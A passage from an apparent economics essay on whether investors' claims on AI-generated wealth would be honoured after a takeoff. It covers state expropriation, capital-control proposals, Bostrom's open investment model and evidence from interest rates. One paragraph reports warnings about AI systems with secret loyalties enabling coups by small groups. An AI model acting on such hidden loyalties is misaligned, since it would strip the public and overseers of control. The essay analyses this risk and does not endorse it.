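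After takeoff, a government could use the income from seized machines to build more. States have often run factories badly because officials lacked the knowledge or motivation of private managers, but AI might supply both. The government could then move from the table's third row, where it uses assets only 40% as well, to the second. Private investors would still be useful if they found opportunities that the state's own AI missed, or if countries were competing for chips and factories that their owners hadn't yet placed anywhere.

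Voters might favour seizure as well, since the poorest half of American households own only 1% of listed shares. If the government took $1,000 of shares and divided them equally among households, the poorest half would hold $500 instead of $10. The United States constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not run the country's steel mills during the Korean War, so he gave them back. A president with an AI-run police force and army would have less need to obey such a ruling.

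Taxation would be easier than seizure, and courts generally don't treat it as a taking. Growiec and colleagues conclude that, in a fully automated economy, only policies aimed at the ownership or income of physical capital, such as computers and robots, would lastingly reduce inequality. Investors in chips and data centres would therefore be the obvious people to tax. A 60% tax on a claim worth 400 would leave 160. The investor who needed 40 more after two years would then need a 25% chance of enforcement instead of 10%.

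Foreign investors are at greater risk because they can't vote. Growiec and colleagues point out that profits that go to foreigners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits that an autonomous AI keeps. A country whose data centres belong to Americans would gain little from an AI boom unless it taxed the data centres or took them over.

### What governments did by 2026

The sharpest conflict so far began in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August and called the government's actions retaliatory.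 In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Investors lost little directly, because Anthropic's main Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about one day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases or demand stronger contractual protection, but its sales more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

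The officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic supply its models on the government's terms. That would have been closer to expropriation, because the state would have decided how to use the company's main asset, even though shareholders would have kept their shares. Nolan also counts nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

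Export controls have cost investors more, though in different companies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there under licence, in return for 25% of the sales. If a chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, Nvidia earns 75 in an unrestricted market, 50 after paying the government and nothing under a ban. Investors in data centres outside China may gain from a ban, because the chips that can't be sold to China become cheaper elsewhere.

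The clearest example of changed terms came five months earlier, in August 2025, when the American government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel had planned factories assuming it could keep the grants without giving the government a stake. Its shareholders kept their shares but owned a smaller part of the company, as Vernon's theory would predict for a company that had already started building.

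All of these governments still wanted private companies to keep investing, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do once they no longer needed investors. Their actions are better evidence that a state can take much of an investment's income while leaving the legal title intact.

### Who would control the machines

If most income came from capital, governments would have to decide what people without capital should live on. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies proposals for this by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. The table lists them from least to most control and adds what each would mean for existing shareholders.

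| Proposal | What citizens receive | Effect on existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They keep ownership and decide what to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | They pay taxes but keep their votes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state becomes a fellow shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Millions of small shareholders join them |
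| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can direct, shut down or destroy | Other owners can stop part of production |

People worry that those in power might eventually stop paying a basic income. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the industrial revolution, perhaps because elites needed educated workers who lived close together and could strike. People whose labour was worthless would have no leverage from striking. A kill switch would let citizens withdraw machines as workers now withdraw labour. Trammell and Ho use the idea to show how far control could go, but admit that it sounds cartoonish and that a badly designed switch would be extremely dangerous.

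They also think the worry may be exaggerated. Developed countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. Rich people pay taxes partly because they would be punished for refusing, and their taxes fund the legal system that punishes those who refuse. This arrangement could continue indefinitely, but it could break down if enough powerful people expected it to. Assadi hopes the same kind of mutual restraint would protect human owners from AIs.

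A government could instead give everyone cash and let them buy whatever shares they wanted. Trammell and Ho see three possible reasons not to. Many people might save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, a benefit that individual buyers wouldn't consider. The state could also manage investments more cheaply than millions of small savers, particularly if only large investors could buy into private companies.

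Existing shareholders might accept some dilution if it made their remaining claims safer. Suppose a company with 100 shares gives 25 new ones to a citizens' fund. Existing owners then hold 80% of the company, so a claim worth 400 falls to 320. If the wider ownership also raises the chance that others honour the claim from 10% to 15%, its expected value rises from 40 to 48. Existing owners gain whenever spreading ownership raises that chance by more than a quarter of its original level, though nobody has measured whether it would.

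### Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people all over the world buy their shares before it arrives. Governments would regulate the companies, strengthen their internal governance and reduce the risk of expropriation. He compares this with a secret state programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. He calls his model very imperfect but thinks it would be more practical than these alternatives if AGI came soon, because companies and stock markets already exist. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

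People without savings can't buy shares. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth, so they would receive about 2% of the gains if everyone invested in proportion to their wealth. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but poor countries would have little to spend.

Foreign shareholders would also depend on a state where they had no vote. Bostrom's model includes protection against expropriation because of this danger. But a promise of protection has the same commitment problem, because the host government would be most tempted to break it after the company had succeeded. Courts in other countries could seize the host's property abroad as compensation, but only while the host was not vastly stronger than those countries.

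A small group could make shareholding irrelevant without changing any company's charter. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whom leaders have always needed and who might refuse orders. They are especially concerned about AI with secret loyalties and about a few people having exclusive access to the best systems. Worldwide shareholding would help against this only if shareholders could see what insiders were doing and stop them. Anthropic's share sale is a partial trial of open investment, but its public shareholders have little ability to do either.

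### French landowners after 1789

The French Revolution shows that some owners can keep their property through an upheaval while others lose it. The revolutionary state confiscated land from nobles who fled abroad, about 16,000 people by the historian Donald Greer's count. Yet Robert Forster argued in *The Survival of the Nobility during the French Revolution* (1967) that most noble families kept the bulk of their estates. Historians commonly put the nobility's share of French land at about a quarter before the Revolution and a fifth afterwards, so nobles as a group kept roughly 80% of their land. Many had stayed in France, and some families bought back confiscated land through relatives or agents.

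Other claims did much worse. The government took over the Catholic Church's land in 1789, and in 1793 it abolished without compensation the remaining feudal dues that peasants owed their lords. In 1797 it repudiated two thirds of its debt and gave bondholders paper that soon became almost worthless.

The restored French monarchy passed a law in 1825 to compensate people for confiscated land with government bonds that had a total face value of nearly 1 billion francs. It let the buyers of that land keep it because they were too numerous to antagonise. At a discount rate of 5%, compensation that arrives after 32 years is worth about a fifth of its face value.

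The nobles who kept their land generally lived on or near it and knew the tenants who farmed it, which gave them practical control that a shareholder in a data centre lacks. The shareholder's claim is more like a feudal due or a government bond, a right to payments from something that other people run. France also still needed its farms to produce food and taxes, whoever owned them, and confiscating all of them would have caused chaos. If AI could run seized property without interruption, even the 80% would be too optimistic a guide.

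### Evidence that could settle the matter

Once Anthropic has more cash than it can usefully spend, if it pays dividends or buys back shares while raising no new money from investors, that would be the first sign that a laboratory's insiders honour investors' claims when they don't have to. If it sets up more funds like the Public Benefit Fund instead, shareholders will have reason to expect it to do the same after takeoff.

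Historical data could test the assumption that governments refrain from seizing assets because they need future investment. Shale oil wells lose most of their output within a few years, so a government that seized them would soon need new investment, while some conventional fields produce for decades. If the assumption is right, governments should have seized long-lived fields much more often than assets that wear out quickly, after allowing for price and the strength of the courts. Comparing countries could also show whether governments become more likely to seize assets as their income from state-owned assets grows.

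Insurers already sell cover against expropriation, and their premiums for data centres could give an early warning. If they expected a 1% chance of total loss each year, they would have to charge at least 1% of the insured value annually. A rise in premiums for data centres but not for nearby warehouses would suggest that insurers think AI itself is increasing the risk. Premiums would reveal less about a takeoff that insurers expected to leave them unable to pay claims.

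## What interest rates and share prices say about expected takeoff

Insurance premiums could reflect what people expect from a takeoff, but investors have far more money in bonds and shares. If many of them expected to become much richer, to die or to lose their property within a few decades, they would pay different prices for these assets today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation, is the best indicator of these expectations.

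Many governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on one of these bonds is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the final payment, so it measures the real interest rate fairly directly. Yields rise when bond prices fall.

### Why riches and death would both raise interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to go without anything now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason at all. In both cases, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, expect people to save less and try to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up until enough of them are willing to lend. The standard formula, with the risk of death written separately, is

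$$r=\rho+\gamma g+m$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *m* is the yearly risk of death, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who expects to consume 20% more next year will value an extra dollar then only 83% as much as a dollar now, so she won't lend a dollar for a year unless she gets at least $1.20 back. Impatience adds about a cent to that.

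With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of death, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. With growth of 2%, adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate to 8%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $41 at a rate of 3% and 33 cents at 21%. Its holder could therefore lose almost all of the bond's value in a takeoff that made everyone rich, even if the government paid her in full.

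Actual rates are far lower. Chow and colleagues reported in a forum post that the 30-year real yield in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of minus 2.4% in 2021. The American yield was around 2.5% for much of 2025. With the same ρ and γ, a 2.5% yield implies growth of 1.5% a year and no risk of death. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

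Uncertainty about whether takeoff will happen makes yields much less informative. A bond's price averages over possible futures, and a fixed payment adds very little to that average in a future where everyone is rich. In the table, growth is 2% for ten years and then either jumps to 20% or stays at 2%.

| Chance of takeoff after ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
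| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" a takeoff within ten years. Low yields are good evidence that investors don't consider one likely. But a 10% chance of one adds only a third of a percentage point to yields, and nobody knows the rate of time preference (ρ) precisely enough to detect a difference that small.

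### How well the formula fits the past

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth over the following ten years or more. Chow and colleagues also found, using data from 89 countries, that interest rates were higher where professional forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years. The data on realised growth are limited. American yields go back only to 1999, which allows just two separate ten-year periods by 2022, and none of the four countries had growth close to that of a takeoff.

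Nobody can check directly how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show any particular effect on interest rates.

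Chow and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If people care only about their consumption relative to others', growth that raises everyone's consumption equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could have the same effect by giving people new uses for money, as cars and telephones did in Trammell's argument about singers. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. In these cases aligned AI could leave interest rates unchanged, but a risk of extinction would still raise them.

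### The risk of dying and the risk of losing the claim

Suppose lenders normally want 3%, and each year there is a 5% chance of disaster. A claim that pays nothing after the disaster must yield 8.4%, because 1.03 ÷ 0.95 is 1.084. The yield on a claim that would survive the disaster depends on what happens to the investor. An investor who dies has no use for any asset, but one who only loses a claim still needs money. The table again uses γ = 1, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to an investor whose consumption halves.

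| Yearly 5% risk | Yield on a claim that survives | Yield on a claim that becomes void |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The investor loses the claim but nothing else changes | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| The investor loses the claim and her consumption halves | −1.9% | 8.4% |

In the last row, the investor accepts a negative return on the surviving claim because it would pay her when she was poor. We can tell whether investors fear death or expropriation from the gap between the two claims' yields, but not from the voidable claim's yield alone, which is the same in every row.

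Government bonds keep their value only if a government still exists to honour them. If investors thought a takeoff would void every claim, Treasury bonds would yield 8.4% too. Their low yields are therefore evidence against a widespread fear that all property will soon be worthless, but investors could still fear that shares in AI laboratories will become worthless. They could also see a modest risk to the bonds themselves, since a 20% chance that the bonds become void at some point in 30 years adds only about three quarters of a percentage point to the yield.

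### What happens to yields when laboratories release new models

The level of interest rates reflects many things besides AI, so economists have also looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

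If new models persuaded investors that takeoff was closer, the formula implies yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of a tenth of a point raises the price by about 2%.

To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times. Within 15 trading days of a release, changes this extreme would arise about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over the full 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

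They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where the corrected figure for the shorter window was below 1%. Dropping any single release made little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

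The formula implies that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme event such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors drew this conclusion from a series of better AI models.

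A lower chance of extreme events cannot be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally useless, so a change in its probability should not affect the price of one relative to the other. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones.

Other economists explain the fall by who buys the bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while bond buyers expect to become poorer and therefore save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, answering that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would gain from AI and want to save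 less. The two sides disagree about whether the people who gain most also determine the price of government bonds.

Yields could also fall if rich people get richer, because they save a larger part of their income and put some of those savings into bonds. Or AI could raise future tax revenue and make Treasury bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the tax explanation, since the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved.

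Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to have the opposite effect. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren replicated the fall in yields using an earlier version of the study, but found that yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median open-weight release. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but with so few releases the difference could be due to chance.

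Theory alone can't determine whether news about AI should raise or lower yields, because the effect depends on who expects to gain and how. For example, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, and found that interest rates would rise substantially beforehand.

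### Why AI shares can be expensive

Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices. If dividends grow with the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, *r* is one percentage point above *g*, so the share is worth 100 times its dividend at any growth rate. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 20% cuts the price from about 33 times the dividend to about 5 times. An AI company's dividends might grow much faster than the economy, but its share price would still reflect both expected profits and expected interest rates.

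A household that fears losing its wages might also pay a high price for AI shares while expecting a poor return from them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the specification and a preface, and AI agents generated the rest. Chen says one result, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written, but the pricing results below don't depend on it.

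In the model, each year brings a small chance of a breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% and halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. Dividends from AI companies grow 3.2-fold, while those from other companies grow by 20%. The paper sets γ at 4, which makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the household after the breakthrough.

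Suppose a share pays $100 in a normal year and $320 after a breakthrough that has a 1% chance. The average payment is $102.20, but the household would pay about $109 for the share, ignoring discounting and ordinary growth. The household accepts an average loss for the same reason people insure their houses against fire. In the full model, a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough makes AI shares worth 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If a fifth of breakthroughs killed everyone, the ratios would be 20.5 and 12.0, because a hedge has no value to people who don't survive.

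The paper points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This fits the model, but technology companies' profits also grew quickly, so hedging may have played no part.

The model assumes that households can't buy the private stakes of founders and early investors. If they could, they would share directly in the gains from the AI that displaced them, and AI shares would lose most of their extra value as insurance. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 eased this restriction slightly. But households can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet, and those companies may own much of the AI that replaces workers.

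It also assumes that somebody honours the shares after the breakthrough. If the chance of this is *h*, the household in the simplified example would pay $99 + $10.10 × *h*, or about $104 if *h* is 50%. The possibility of a breakthrough raises the price above $100 only if *h* exceeds about 10%. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* suggested 1% or 2%, which would make AI shares useless as a hedge.

### Whether investors can profit from being right

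Low yields reflect what well-informed investors expect only if those investors can profit when everyone else is wrong. Someone who expected a takeoff could borrow at long-term rates, or sell borrowed bonds and hope to buy them back for less. But if she had to wait until the takeoff to profit, by then she would be either dead or so rich that the money hardly mattered. She might do better to spend more now, but one person's spending has no visible effect on interest rates. Most fund managers couldn't wait either, because their clients would leave after a few years of losses.

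She could win sooner if other investors changed their minds before takeoff. A rise in the 30-year yield from 2.5% to 3.5% would cut the price of a single-payment bond by a quarter. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were badly wrong, investors could make $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone. This argument is convincing for a slow takeoff, because other investors would have years to notice. In a fast takeoff, yields might stay low until a few weeks beforehand.

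Yields also reflect forecasts of inflation risk, government borrowing, ageing populations and ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would outweigh all of these. It would if investors confidently expected it, but if they saw only a small chance of it, the other influences could easily hide its effect on yields.

Investors in different markets may have different forecasts. Wachter and Wachter infer from technology companies' enormous capital spending that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain. PIMCO, which earns money when people buy its bond funds, thinks AI may lower real interest rates in the medium term even if it speeds up growth later.

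### Price movements that would separate the three views

Suppose news arrives that takeoff is much closer than investors had thought. Each of the three views implies a different combination of price changes.

| Price | Owners of capital gain most | Claims become void | Claims hold but earn little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of AI companies | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| Shares of companies with scarce land and power | Rise | Fall | Rise |
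| Extra yield on long-term company bonds over government bonds | Little change | Rises for nearly all companies | Rises mainly for AI companies |
| Real yield on long-term government bonds | Rises if gains are widespread, may fall if bond buyers lose out | Rises if government bonds are at risk too, may fall otherwise | Rises as customers become richer |

Government bond yields are the least useful of these because they could move in either direction under two of the views. Shares in companies that own land and power are more useful, since competition among AI companies would help these owners but a general collapse of property rights would not. The fall in technology shares in late 2026 had several causes, so it doesn't fit neatly into any column.

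Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the model releases that brought forecasts forward, and company bonds did not become riskier relative to Treasury bonds. This does not support the view that investors fear losing their claims. But it is weak evidence, because none of those models came close to starting a takeoff, and Nvidia's share price moves so much in an ordinary month that a small effect would not show.

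Comparing short and long bonds from the same company would be a sharper test. Alphabet and Meta have both sold bonds that mature within five years and bonds that mature in 40 years or more. If investors came to believe that company debt had a 1% chance of becoming void in each year after 2035, they would want roughly one extra percentage point of annual interest for those years and nothing extra on the short bonds. Fear of ordinary bankruptcy after overspending on chips would raise the yield on the short bonds too.
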